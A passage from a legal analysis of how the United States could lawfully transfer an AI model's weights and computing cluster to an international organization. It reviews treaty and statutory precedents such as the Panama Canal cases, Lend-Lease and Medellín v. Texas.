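*Edwards* binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the D.C. Circuit. Courts elsewhere may disagree with it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but that doesn't mean it agreed with the result.

The decision also has a procedural weakness. The judges ruled on the constitutional question without first deciding whether the House members could sue, because they thought the constitutional answer was clear and the Senate was about to vote. The Supreme Court disapproved of that order in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). House members probably could not sue today, since the Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that six members of Congress could not challenge a statute they said had reduced their power. An AI company that still claimed rights in its weights would have a better chance of being heard, and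 it could ask a court to follow MacKinnon.

Government lawyers can still cite *Edwards*, the leading decision, which favours them, but relying on it alone would be a large risk. Congress would have to pass a statute anyway to condemn the company's assets, and another to pay for them if the first did not. It could add a few words allowing the transfer, as it did in the Chamizal Act. The dispute would matter more if the government already owned the assets, perhaps through a voluntary sale, and the President wanted to avoid a hostile House.

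### Congress's answer

The Senate approved the canal treaty in April 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary. The House had lost in court, but the new arrangements still needed legislation and money. Congress passed the Panama Canal Act in September 1979, four days before the treaty took effect.

The Act reads as a reply to *Edwards*. In the U.S. Code's *Congressional restraints on property transfers and tax expenditures*, Congress expressly invokes its authority under the Property Clause. Another provision, in the Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, forbids any disposal of American property in Panama "except pursuant to law enacted by the Congress". Congress then authorized the Secretary of State to convey the railroad on 1 October 1979 and other property later, as the treaty provided. Before each later transfer, the President had to identify the property, certify whether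 Panama was complying with the treaty, and explain the timing. At first he had to report 180 days ahead, but Congress removed that waiting period in 1985. The canal itself could not pass to Panama before 31 December 1999.

Congress cannot overrule a court's reading of the Constitution by statute, so the Act did not settle who was right, and President Carter signed it without having to give up his view. The canal changed hands under both a treaty and a statute, which satisfied both the majority's view of the Constitution and the dissent's.

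Congress could use the same technique for AI by authorizing the international body to receive the weights in stages, with a report before each stage, and forbidding any other transfer. Staging would work better for chips than for weights, because once the body has a complete copy of the weights, the government has little left to withhold.

### The President acting alone

Both opinions in *Edwards* concern treaties. A President who relied on a sole executive agreement, with no vote in either house, would have a much weaker case. In *Sioux Tribe v. United States* (1942), presidents had reserved public land for the tribe by executive order and later cancelled the reservation. The Supreme Court denied the tribe compensation because the orders had never given it ownership. Only Congress could dispose of the land, and it had not authorized the President to do so.

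Defenders of presidential power usually respond by citing the destroyer transfer of 1940. That summer, Britain expected a German invasion and was badly short of ships. Roosevelt agreed to give it fifty old American destroyers in exchange for 99-year rights to bases in the Caribbean region. Britain granted further bases in Newfoundland and Bermuda as gifts. Roosevelt made the agreement without asking Congress, then sent it the completed text and a legal opinion by his Attorney General, Robert Jackson. The American Presidency Project (1940) reproduces both documents.

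Jackson mentioned the President's military and diplomatic powers but relied mainly on statutes to justify transferring the ships. An 1883 law restricted sales of old naval vessels "unless the President of the United States shall otherwise direct in writing". A law passed two months before the opinion required the Chief of Naval Operations to certify that a ship was "not essential to the defense of the United States". Jackson advised that the admiral could take into account what the country would get in return, so the destroyers were not essential if the bases were worth more to American defence. The Navy had already sold fifty stripped ships of the same design as scrap for $5,260 to $6,800 each.

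Jackson refused to approve a transfer of small torpedo boats, known as mosquito boats, that were still under construction. He refused because a 1917 neutrality law prohibited sending out a warship built for a country at war, and the unfinished boats would have fallen under it. MacKinnon later took the refusal as proof that only Congress can authorize a disposal, but that was not Jackson's reason.

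The opinion was controversial from the start. *Attorney General Robert Jackson's Brief Encounter* (Casto 2010) recounts that on 2 August Roosevelt and his cabinet still thought they needed legislation. An early draft of the opinion argued that Congress could not limit the President's authority at all, but Jackson deleted the argument. He later admitted that "a respectable argument" could have been made against his conclusion. CFR's *TWE Remembers* says critics would call his reading of the statutes "tortured". A textbook that reprints an extract from the opinion, *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers* (1940), nevertheless describes it as a key precedent for a President's independent power to dispose of military property.

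That claim is too strong, at least for the test case. Jackson found statutes that recognized the President's right to dispose of ships, and nothing similar seems to exist for AI models. He also stressed that the United States was taking on no future obligations, since it could use the bases or abandon them. A founding member of a nine-state body would take on many obligations. The ships were also exchanged for bases, which is easier to defend than a gift.

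In the early 1970s the Navy began selling vessels to other countries after removing them from its register, which meant it did not need congressional approval, according to the Ford Library's *S3734 To Approve the Sale* (1976). Congress responded in 1974 by tightening the rules. The U.S. Code's *Disposals to foreign nations* now requires a law to transfer any naval vessel that is over 3,000 tons or less than 20 years old to another nation.

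### Lend-Lease

Six months after the destroyer deal, Roosevelt got statutory authority for such transfers. The U.S. Congress' *An Act to Promote the Defense of the United States* (1941), usually called the Lend-Lease Act, is the best American model for a broad power to give property to allies. It allowed the President, despite any other law, to have departments "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" military goods to the government of any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. He could set the terms and accept any "direct or indirect benefit" as payment, so a transfer could amount to a gift.

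Congress also set limits. The President could dispose of no more than $1.3 billion worth of goods bought with money already appropriated, and he had to consult the head of the Army or Navy about existing stocks. The Act originally let him make new agreements only until 30 June 1943, but Congress later extended the deadline. Recipients had to promise not to pass anything on without the President's consent, and the government had to protect American patent owners.

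Lend-Lease has expired, and Congress would have to change several of its terms to use it for the test case. Only governments could receive goods, so a new Act would need to name the international body. The ban on passing goods on would need an exception for the nine members, or the body could not share a model with the states that own it. The old Act allowed officials to communicate technical information only if it related to goods they were also supplying, so a new Act would need to cover a model given without any hardware. Congress also reserved the right to end the programme early by a resolution that the President did not have to sign. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it can no longer take back a power that way and would have to rely on an end date.

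### The disposal laws already in force

An administration that wanted to avoid a new vote in Congress would look to existing statutes. Several allow the government to transfer property, but each was written for another purpose.

| Law | International organizations? | Intangible property? | Gifts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus property law | Possibly as buyers | Probably, but not government records | Mostly to state agencies and some non-profits |
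| Excess defense articles | No, countries only | Doubtful | Yes |
| Arms Export Control Act | Yes, if eligible | Some military information | No, sale or lease |
| Military assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act | Yes, if eligible | Some military information | Yes, with conditions |
| Section 607 of the Foreign Assistance Act | Yes | Possibly, as information | No, the recipient pays |
| UN Participation Act, section 7 | The United Nations | Possibly, as assistance | Mainly loans and services |

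Surplus property law, in title 40 of the US Code, lets the General Services Administration dispose of property that no federal agency needs. Its definition of property includes "any interest in property", which is broad enough to cover software, but it excludes government records, and lawyers might dispute whether model weights are records. The larger obstacle is that officials would have to declare a leading AI model surplus, which would be hard to reconcile with telling eight allies that it was valuable. The chips might qualify in a few years, once they were obsolete. The rules are easier for surplus property abroad, but the test case's cluster is in the United States.

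The law on excess military equipment has a similar problem. The U.S. Code's *Authority to transfer excess defense articles* lets the President transfer such equipment "to countries". The equipment must come from existing Defense Department stocks, and the transfer must not harm American military readiness. The President may give the equipment away where that is preferable to selling it. But the international body is not a country, and a newly seized cluster is hardly excess. The United States could perhaps give old chips to the other eight states separately and consent to their passing the chips on to the body.

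The Arms Export Control Act is more promising for the cluster. The U.S. Code's *Sales from stocks* provision lets the President sell military goods and services from Defense Department stocks to eligible countries or international organizations. If the Defense Department held the chips and used them for military work, they could plausibly count as military goods. The Act's definition of a defence service also includes recorded information relating to military goods or services. That definition fits a model trained to guide drones much better than a general-purpose model. The international body would have to pay, because the provision authorizes sales rather than gifts.

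For gifts, the closest existing law is the military assistance part of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. The U.S. Code's *Military Assistance* (2022) lets the President provide military goods by loan or grant to a friendly country "or international organization" if he finds that this will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The U.S. Code's *Furnishing of defense articles or related training or other defense service* section requires a recipient to let American officials observe how it uses the goods and, unless the President agrees otherwise, to return what it no longer needs. Grants to any one country above $3 million a year need a special presidential determination. A body that held its cluster on these terms would not have the free ownership promised in the test case. The law, which Congress wrote for military aid, also does not clearly authorize giving the body a general-purpose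 model.

Section 607 of the same Act allows any federal agency to supply goods and services to international organizations that pay for them. Its definition of services includes technical help and information. An agency might use the section to sell computing time to the international body, but only if the sale serves the Act's development purposes. It is unclear whether the section also allows an agency to give up ownership of software.

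Section 7 of the UN Participation Act fits worst. It lets the President lend equipment and provide assistance at the United Nations' request, to support the peaceful settlement of disputes. The nine-state organization would be separate from the United Nations, and it would train models rather than settle disputes.

A President could try to combine these laws, for example by selling the chips under one and the computing time under another, but would still have no convincing authority to give away the weights. Courts also want clear statutory language before they accept that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political importance. A gift worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be easy to challenge on that ground if it relied on a law meant for property like old trucks.

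### Does copying a file count as disposal?

The government could try to avoid the problem by giving the body a copy of the weights and keeping the original. To dispose of something ordinarily means to part with it, and the United States would still have its file. Federal agencies also share intelligence and technical data with allies without treating each exchange as a disposal of property. The Lend-Lease Act partly supports the distinction, since it let officials "dispose of" goods but "communicate" information, though elsewhere it refers to the "disposition" of information. The Panama Canal Act gave agencies separate permission to transfer any record "or copy thereof" to Panama. Congress may have thought the agencies needed that permission, or it may have included it only as a precaution.

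The government can dispose of property while keeping some rights in it. In *United States v. Gratiot* (1840), the Supreme Court held that Congress's power to dispose of public land included leasing lead mines, although the government kept the land. The naval vessels law likewise counts leases and loans as disposals. When Congress authorized agencies to license federally owned patents, it included licences that leave the government free to use the invention and license it to others.

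The right to keep others out is also central to owning a trade secret, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Monsanto*. If the United States gives eight allies a copy they may keep and use as they like, it has given up much of that right, even though its own file is unchanged.

On the other hand, attorneys general have long accepted that a department can let someone use federal property under a licence it can revoke at any time. The government could use that rule to let the body's staff run the model on American servers, because it could cut off their access immediately. Revoking the licence would achieve much less if a copy were on a server in the Netherlands, because the United States could not be sure that nobody had kept the file.

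A court would therefore probably treat supervised access as a licence and a permanent, unrestricted copy as a disposal, though no court has decided how the Property Clause applies to copying a file. The answer could also depend on how the nine states store the weights. If they split the encrypted file among themselves, as Forethought proposes, the United States can still argue that it has disposed of nothing as long as it keeps a complete copy. That argument fails if it deletes the copy, because it can then run the model only with the cooperation of five other governments.

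## Which kind of agreement could commit the United States?

In the test case, the United States would have to transfer property and also agree with eight other states to found the organization, to accept its votes and, under Forethought's draft, to bar anyone in America from training a very large model without the organization's approval. An Article II treaty could commit the United States to all of this, but a sole executive agreement could not. A congressional-executive agreement could probably make these commitments, although some scholars think promises this important belong in a treaty.

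| Route | Votes needed | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | The Treaty Clause | Cannot spend money |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority of each house, plus the President's signature | Congress's own powers, joined to the President's power over foreign relations | Congress must have power over the subject |
| Sole executive agreement | None | The President's own powers, such as military command and the recognition of governments | Cannot override a statute |

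A statute is harder to pass than the table suggests, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. A treaty needs 67 if every senator votes. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993 by 234 votes to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate, according to Fletcher's opinion in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001). It would have failed as a treaty, because it would have needed the votes of 66 of those 99 senators.

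If the President chose a treaty, the House would still have to approve the seizure and the money for it, and he would also need the votes of 67 senators. He might want a treaty anyway, because nobody could then argue that he had used the wrong procedure.

Most international agreements the United States makes rest at least partly on statutes. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 11,698 executive agreements and 702 treaties under Article II, according to a State Department count cited in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley 2024). Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval* reports that 88.3% of agreements from 1946 to 1972 had at least some statutory basis, while 5.5% rested solely on the President's powers.

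Congress can approve an agreement after seeing the text, as it did with NAFTA, or authorize a whole class of agreements in advance, as it did with Lend-Lease. The United States supplied its allies with about $40 billion worth of goods under the Lend-Lease agreements. Advance authorization would be risky for an AI project, because Congress would be approving the voting rules and the limits on domestic training without seeing them, and these matter as much as the transfer itself.

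### How the United States joined earlier organizations

| Organization | Year | Route |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 1934 | Joint resolution |
| United Nations | 1945 | Article II treaty |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank | 1945 | Statute |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 1948 | Joint resolution |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | Article II treaty |

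The United States mostly used treaties to join bodies concerned with war and nuclear technology, and majority votes in both houses of Congress to join those concerned with labour, money and health. But the Constitution doesn't require that division, and senators in 1943 didn't think it did. That year the Senate passed the Connally Resolution, which said the United States could join an international authority to prevent aggression "through its constitutional processes". Senators understood those words to allow either a treaty or a majority vote in both houses, according to the Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996).

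Presidents have also usually sent arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. A State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that they had done so with all but one of the significant agreements of recent decades. However, President Nixon submitted the 1972 SALT I interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution. Congress also approved American participation in an early-warning system in the Sinai in 1975 and in a peacekeeping force there in 1981.

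The AI body would resemble the IMF in having shareholders, weighted votes and valuable assets, and the IAEA in dealing with a technology that has both civilian and military uses. Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought modelled its plan, is a precedent for using a statute, since the United States joined the interim version in 1964 by an executive agreement under a 1962 statute. But Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, and a senator who thinks of advanced AI as a weapon will see the IAEA as the better precedent.

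One practical advantage of a statute is that both houses of Congress can limit what the United States may later agree to within the international body. When Congress authorized membership in the IMF, it barred the President from agreeing to change the American quota or amend the IMF's charter without congressional approval. A statute for the AI body could likewise bar the American delegate from supporting certain major decisions unless Congress has voted first. The Senate can also attach conditions to a treaty, but the House has no part in writing them.

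### Are treaties and statutes interchangeable?

The modern debate began with NAFTA. In *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that presidents may now use either a treaty or an act of Congress for any important agreement. They based this on later history, not on what the founders intended. The Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and during the Second many Americans feared that a minority of senators would block the next peace settlement too. The President, the House and public opinion pressed for an alternative, and the Senate gave way when it accepted the IMF and the World Bank by statute. Ackerman and Golove thought this settlement had changed the Constitution in substance without a formal amendment.

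Laurence Tribe replied the same year in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*. He argued that the Constitution has its own amendment procedure, which a series of political victories cannot replace. He also argued that the two-thirds rule protects minorities of states from agreements they strongly oppose, and that this protection does little if a President who lacks the votes in the Senate can choose a different form of agreement. Tribe accepted that presidents may make many lesser agreements without the Senate. He would identify these by their effect on national or state sovereignty, but he admitted that the line was hard to draw.

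In *Treaties' End* (2008), Oona Hathaway went further than Ackerman and Golove. She argued that the United States should use statutes for nearly all its international agreements, because they give the House a vote and let Congress approve an agreement and the law needed to carry it out at the same time. She would still use treaties where Congress lacks the power to legislate. John Yoo argued in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001) that statutes are the right form for subjects that the Constitution gives to Congress, such as trade. He argued that the government must still use treaties where the President and Congress share power, as they do over arms control and alliances, or where Congress has no power at all.

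Under Tribe's test, the AI agreement would almost certainly have to be a treaty, because it would let six governments jointly decide what the country's most powerful model may be used for and would limit what companies may build in the United States. Under Yoo's view, the agreement would have to be split. A statute could cover the gift of the cluster and the rules for domestic training, because Congress has power over federal property and commerce. A promise about military uses of the model would look more like arms control, so Yoo would send it to the Senate as a treaty.

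The founding charter and the transfer of assets could be separate agreements. An organization with international personality can make agreements, as Kirgis (1997) notes in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. The nine states could therefore sign a founding charter, which the Senate would approve as a treaty. The United States could later agree with the body itself to transfer the assets, and Congress would approve that second agreement by statute.

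Government lawyers have long thought a statute sufficient. In 1996, the White House asked the Justice Department whether Congress could authorize changes to a missile treaty without the Senate's separate consent. The department said it could, and called the constitutionality of congressional-executive agreements "firmly established." Congress could therefore apparently approve the permanent arrangement in Forethought's plan by statute, even if the interim agreement it replaced were a treaty.

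Past practice strongly supports the department's answer, but the case law is thinner than "firmly established" suggests. Its main authority is *Field v. Clark* (1892), in which importers challenged a law that let the President impose duties on sugar, coffee and other goods from countries that treated American exports unfairly. The Supreme Court dealt mostly with whether Congress had given away its legislative power, and rejected the complaint about the treaty power in a few lines. The case also concerned tariff bargains, which are very different from membership in an organization that owns a frontier model.

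### Why a court might refuse to decide

Labour unions and a group that promotes American-made goods sued over NAFTA in Alabama, claiming it was void because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. The trial judge ruled for the government. In 2001 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit told him to dismiss the case without deciding whether NAFTA was valid. Judge Fletcher wrote that the unions had a real injury, since some of their members had probably lost work, but that the choice of procedure for approving NAFTA was a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress.

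Her main reason was that nobody had offered a usable test. The unions said that "major and significant" agreements had to be treaties but never defined the phrase. Tribe's sovereignty test didn't help, because even an ordinary tariff agreement limits sovereignty somewhat. She also worried about undoing half a century of trade agreements, and she noticed that no senator had claimed the Senate alone had the right to approve NAFTA. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

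The decision helps the government less in the test case than it might seem to. Fletcher confined it to commercial agreements, where Congress has an express power over foreign trade, and the AI agreement would be partly military. Fletcher also said that presidents do not have unlimited freedom to avoid the Treaty Clause, and a senator might well claim the Senate's prerogative this time. The Supreme Court has since become less willing to let courts avoid such cases. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), it told the lower courts to decide a dispute between Congress and the President over the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, although the subject was diplomatically sensitive.

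The outcome is hard to predict, but a careful government lawyer could reasonably expect to win, either because the court would refuse to decide or because it would accept eighty years of practice.

If the government lost in court, the United States might still owe its partners what it had promised. Fletcher observed that the President's signature had arguably bound the country under international law, regardless of how an American court ruled on the procedure.

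### How far the treaty power reaches

A treaty can sometimes let Congress pass a law that it could not pass otherwise. In the 1910s two federal trial courts struck down a law protecting migratory birds because they thought hunting was a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden named Holland from enforcing the new law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld both the treaty and the law. Justice Holmes wrote that the birds crossed borders, that only national action "in concert with that of another power" could protect them, and that nothing in the Constitution forbade the treaty.

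Holmes also questioned whether a treaty needed anything more than the correct formalities to be valid. His remark alarmed people who feared that a President and the Senate could use treaties to escape the Constitution, and it helped inspire an unsuccessful campaign in the 1950s to amend the Constitution. Justice Black answered this fear in *Reid v. Covert*, the case of the sergeant's wife. The Constitution makes statutes supreme law if Congress passes them "in pursuance" of it, but uses looser words for treaties. Black explained that the founders chose them to keep older treaties in force, including those that ended the Revolutionary War, and did not mean to free new treaties from constitutional limits.

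Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, but the principle has not been in serious doubt since. Courts have rarely applied it directly. According to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, the Supreme Court appears never to have held a treaty unconstitutional.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) gave the Supreme Court a chance to reconsider *Holland*. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on things a former friend would touch, giving her a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six of them said Congress had not made it clear enough that the statute covered an ordinary local assault, so they did not need to reconsider *Holland*. Justice Scalia would have held that a treaty cannot give Congress new legislative powers, and Justice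 Thomas argued for limiting treaties to genuinely international subjects.

Congress probably doesn't need *Holland* to carry out the AI agreement, because it already has power over federal property, defence, and interstate and foreign commerce, and those powers cover data centres and companies that sell their models nationwide. That also removes the main reason for preferring a treaty to a statute. *Bond* is more useful as advice on drafting. If Congress wants the training limit to bind universities and small firms as well as the leading companies, it should say so in the statute.

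### What the President could do alone

Presidents have made important agreements without any vote. The best-known cases upholding such agreements arose from Franklin Roosevelt's recognition of the Soviet Union in 1933, when the Soviet government assigned to the United States its claims to Russian assets held in America. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937) and *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court let the federal government collect the assets, even where state law would have prevented it. Those cases are a poor precedent for the test case because Roosevelt acquired assets for the United States, whereas this President would be giving them away.

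Two other episodes come closer. In 1953 President Eisenhower agreed to give up the rights over the Amami Islands that the United States held under its peace treaty with Japan. The Justice Department found no earlier statute that authorized this, and treated a 1960 law on the neighbouring islands as Congress's implied approval. In 1977 President Carter agreed to return the Hungarian crown jewels, which American forces had kept since the end of the Second World War. Senator Bob Dole sued, saying the agreement had to be a treaty, and a federal appeals court refused to decide. But the United States was keeping the jewels for Hungary and had never claimed to own them, whereas in the test case the government would have paid for the weights and would hold title to them.

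An agreement that a President makes alone also fails if it conflicts with a statute. In 1948 the State Department arranged for Canada to allow exports of seed potatoes only if the buyers would use them for planting. The government later sued an importer, Guy W. Capps, Inc., whose potatoes had ended up on sale as food. In 1953 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held the agreement void because it bypassed the procedure Congress had set for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds, so the ruling carries less weight, but it fits the reasoning in *Youngstown*.

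The President could still negotiate the whole agreement, sign it on condition that Congress approves, and promise to ask for the necessary laws. As commander in chief, he could probably also arrange some military cooperation around the model, if no statute forbade it. But he could not found the body, hand over the assets and restrict American companies on his signature alone.

### Would giving up a model count as disarmament?

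Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code might block an attempt to rely on the President's powers or on old legislation. It bars officials from using an Act of Congress to commit the country to a "militarily significant" cut or cap in its forces or armaments, unless a treaty or further legislation authorizes the commitment. Congress passed the original version in 1961 and added the words about military significance in 1994.

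Giving the international body a copy of a general-purpose model would probably not fall under this section. The United States could keep using the model, so it would have reduced nothing. Such a model is also probably not an armament. A nearby section on reports about weapons programmes lists armaments separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress did not regard the two as the same.

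The argument is stronger if the armed forces already use the model to plan cyberattacks or guide weapons, and the agreement requires the government to delete its own copy. The training limit might be a bigger problem, because if the Pentagon needed the body's approval to train a military model using more than 10^27 operations, the United States would have accepted a limit on a future weapon. Arms control agreements usually impose limits of this kind. No court has applied the section to software, so all of this is inference from its wording.

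A President acting alone could argue that the section doesn't cover his action, because it applies to actions under "this chapter or any other Act" and he is relying on the Constitution. The present wording gives him slightly more room than the 1961 version, which said "any other law". The argument wouldn't help him much, since he would still have no power to dispose of the property. A treaty or a statute would satisfy the section equally well.

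### Reporting to Congress

The Case-Zablocki Act, passed in 1972, requires the executive branch to tell Congress about agreements that are not Article II treaties. Under amendments Congress passed in 2022 to tighten the act, the State Department must at least once a month send congressional leaders and committees the text of each new agreement, with a detailed account of its legal authority. If the department relies on the President's constitutional powers, it must explain why. It must also publish most agreements within 120 days of their taking effect, though not classified ones.

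Bradley and two colleagues obtained thousands of the earlier explanations, covering 1989 to 2017, and found their claims of legal authority "often debatable and sometimes highly doubtful". Compliance with the new rules has been mixed. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, July 2026) describes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the State Department failed to meet its duties under the Act from 2023 to 2025. According to the Cato Institute (2026), nearly a third of 311 unclassified agreements and non-binding instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were late.

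The Act covers some non-binding arrangements too, but exempts those made under military or intelligence authority. The Pentagon could therefore begin sharing access to a model under a non-binding arrangement that it doesn't have to report under the Act. Creating an organization with legal personality, however, would require a binding agreement.

Reporting also comes too late to keep the weights secret. The Act requires officials to consult the Secretary of State before they conclude an agreement, but Congress may not receive the text until weeks after the signing. Congress has sometimes cut off funds to punish late reporting. A cutoff could stop later payments to the international body, but eight governments might already have the weights by then.

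## Would the agreement transfer the assets by itself?

If the nine states sign the agreement, the Senate consents, and the President ratifies it as a treaty, the United States owes the international body five things, but the body may not yet own any of them. American courts call a treaty provision self-executing if it takes effect as domestic law on ratification, without a further statute. Other provisions still bind the United States under international law, but they create no rights that American courts will enforce (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Those provisions need implementing legislation, a statute that gives them domestic effect.

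The states could probably word the transfer clause so that title to the cluster and the weights passed immediately. Other parts of the agreement would still need legislation, because a treaty cannot appropriate money or create crimes.

### One sentence, read two ways

The rule comes from a lawsuit over land in Louisiana. In 1819 Spain ceded Florida to the United States under a treaty providing that earlier Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. Foster and Elam claimed a tract under a Spanish grant of 1804 and sued David Neilson, who was occupying it. An Act of Congress had annulled such grants, so they needed the treaty to override the Act.

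The claimants lost in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), where the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the treaty itself confirmed the grants or only pledged the United States to pass laws confirming them. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that if the article had declared the grants "hereby confirmed", it would have acted directly on them and repealed any conflicting statute. But the article said the grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which seemed to him like the language of a contract, so Congress had to confirm them.

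Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its reading of the same article. The case concerned 2,000 acres in Florida that a Spanish governor had granted to Juan Percheman. This time the judges had a translation of the Spanish text, which was as authoritative as the English and said that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Marshall concluded that the English words could also mean that the grants were confirmed "by force of the instrument itself". That reading fit the general rule that people keep their private property when territory passes from one country to another.

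The nine founders have at least six official languages among them, so they should agree which language version prevails. The body's lawyers also couldn't rely on everything that helped Percheman, because he already had a Spanish title that the treaty only had to preserve, while the international body would first have to be given one.

### Medellín v. Texas

The leading modern case concerned José Ernesto Medellín, a murderer on death row in Texas. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had failed to tell Medellín and 50 other Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. It held that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences, regardless of state procedural rules. President George W. Bush announced that state courts would comply, but the Texas courts refused Medellín's request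 for a review.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Medellín by six votes to three. Everyone agreed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally. But in the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, and Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought the veto would be pointless if American courts had to enforce the judgment anyway.

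The President's order didn't help Medellín either. The Court held that only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, and that a President who tries to do so alone acts against Congress's implied will. The President may still comply with the treaty by other lawful means. Congress passed no law in time, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision goes. McGinnis and Shane, in *Article II, Section 2*, think it may suggest a presumption against self-execution unless the treaty's text clearly indicates otherwise. Vázquez (2016), in *Four Problems with the Draft Restatement’s Treatment of Treaty Self-Execution*, argues for the opposite presumption where the only question is what the treaty's parties intended. He points out that the Constitution makes all treaties supreme law and that the Supreme Court has enforced many of them without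 asking whether they were self-executing.

Sloss (2012) argues that the debate conflates two questions: what the treaty obliges the United States to do, and which American officials must do it. International law answers only the first. The distinction is useful when drafting a transfer clause, because a clause can state clearly what the United States owes and still leave a judge unsure whether the President or Congress must deliver it.

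### Two invented transfer clauses

Both of the following clauses are invented for the test case. The first is a promise:

> The United States shall transfer to the Organization, within 90 days of this Agreement's entry into force, title to the assets listed in the Annex.

The other is meant to work immediately:

> On this Agreement's entry into force, the United States hereby transfers to the Organization title to the assets listed in the Annex, and no further legislation is necessary for that purpose.

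Diplomats have used both promises to transfer territory and words that transfer it immediately. In a secret treaty of 1800, which Marshall quotes in *Foster*, Spain "promises and engages" to return Louisiana to France. When France sold the territory to the United States in 1803, the treaty's words were "doth hereby cede".

A court would probably hold that the promise clause is not self-executing, because the United States promises to act later and the 90 days imply that somebody still has to do so. The body's lawyers would reply that Roberts contrasted "undertakes to comply" with "shall" and "must", which he seemed to treat as stronger. But he also cited *Foster*, where the Court read "shall be" as a promise, so "shall" alone is weak evidence that a clause is self-executing. If the 90 days ran out, the United States would be in breach, but the body could not get an American judge to order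 delivery of the weights. The President could hand over anything that a statute already allowed him to give away, but under the reasoning in *Medellín* he could not treat the promise itself as his authority.

The immediate clause has a much better chance of transferring the assets by itself. It uses the "hereby" that Marshall was looking for and disclaims any need for a statute. In the Panama Canal case, a federal appeals court accepted that a treaty can convey federal property directly. If a later court followed the dissent in that case, the clause would fail however well the states had drafted it.

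Even a valid immediate clause would leave plenty undone:

- It passes only what the United States owns that day, which for the leased cloud capacity may be a few months' use.
- Title is not delivery. France ceded Louisiana in April 1803, but its commissioner did not hand over New Orleans until 20 December. Somebody would still have to copy the weights and give the body's engineers access to the cluster.
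- The Annex would have to specify whether the body gets a copy of the weights or the only copy.
- Direction of the project is not a piece of property, and a conveyance of title would not by itself make the body's later decisions binding in the United States.

Even if the agreement described itself as self-executing, the Senate could declare that it is not. The Senate can consent to a treaty on conditions, and the President cannot ratify unless he accepts them. In 2010 it approved treaties on trade in military equipment with the United Kingdom and Australia, two of the test case's eight partners. The preambles described the treaties as self-executing in the United States, but the Senate declared that they were not, and Congress passed a statute to carry them out.

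### What a treaty cannot do without a statute

The clearest limit on what an agreement can do by itself is the ban on spending money without an appropriation. After the Jay Treaty debate, the House voted the funds but also passed a resolution claiming the right to decide whether to carry out such a treaty. Congress has apparently followed that precedent ever since, according to FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*, which reproduces a Library of Congress commentary.

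Lawyers also widely agree that only a statute can make something a crime. The rule is less certain for taxes and tariffs, because the evidence is mostly practice. The House has always insisted on legislation to carry out treaties that change tariffs, and the Senate has accepted this. The commentary calls it "debatable" whether treaties on other subjects need a statute. One authority it quotes would also require a statute for obligations addressed to governments rather than private people, including those to cede territory and to take part in international organizations. On that view, most of the AI agreement would need a statute.

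The rest of this part is inference, since nobody has applied these rules to an AI project.

Compensating the company's former owners requires an appropriation. One may already exist in the Judgment Fund, a permanent fund that pays many court awards against the United States. It could probably cover an award the company won in the Court of Federal Claims, but not a price the government negotiated without a lawsuit. A Congress concerned about its budget would also be unlikely to rely on a fund meant for lost lawsuits to pay $260 billion, the figure in the earlier invented example.

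Running costs are harder to secure because they recur every year, and Congress normally approves such money one year at a time. If the body costs $40 billion a year and members pay in proportion to their equity, the American share is $20.8 billion. In the 1990s Congress withheld part of the US's UN dues, although the UN Charter obliges members to pay. The eight partners should expect the same risk.

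Security offences would need new legislation, even if the existing ones seem broad. The federal law against stealing government property would stop protecting the cluster once the body owned it. The law against stealing trade secrets would probably still protect the weights. Neither law would cover an engineer who ignored the body's security rules without stealing anything, or a company that trained a model above the 10^27 limit. A treaty could perhaps forbid the training run, but imprisoning anyone for it would require a statute.

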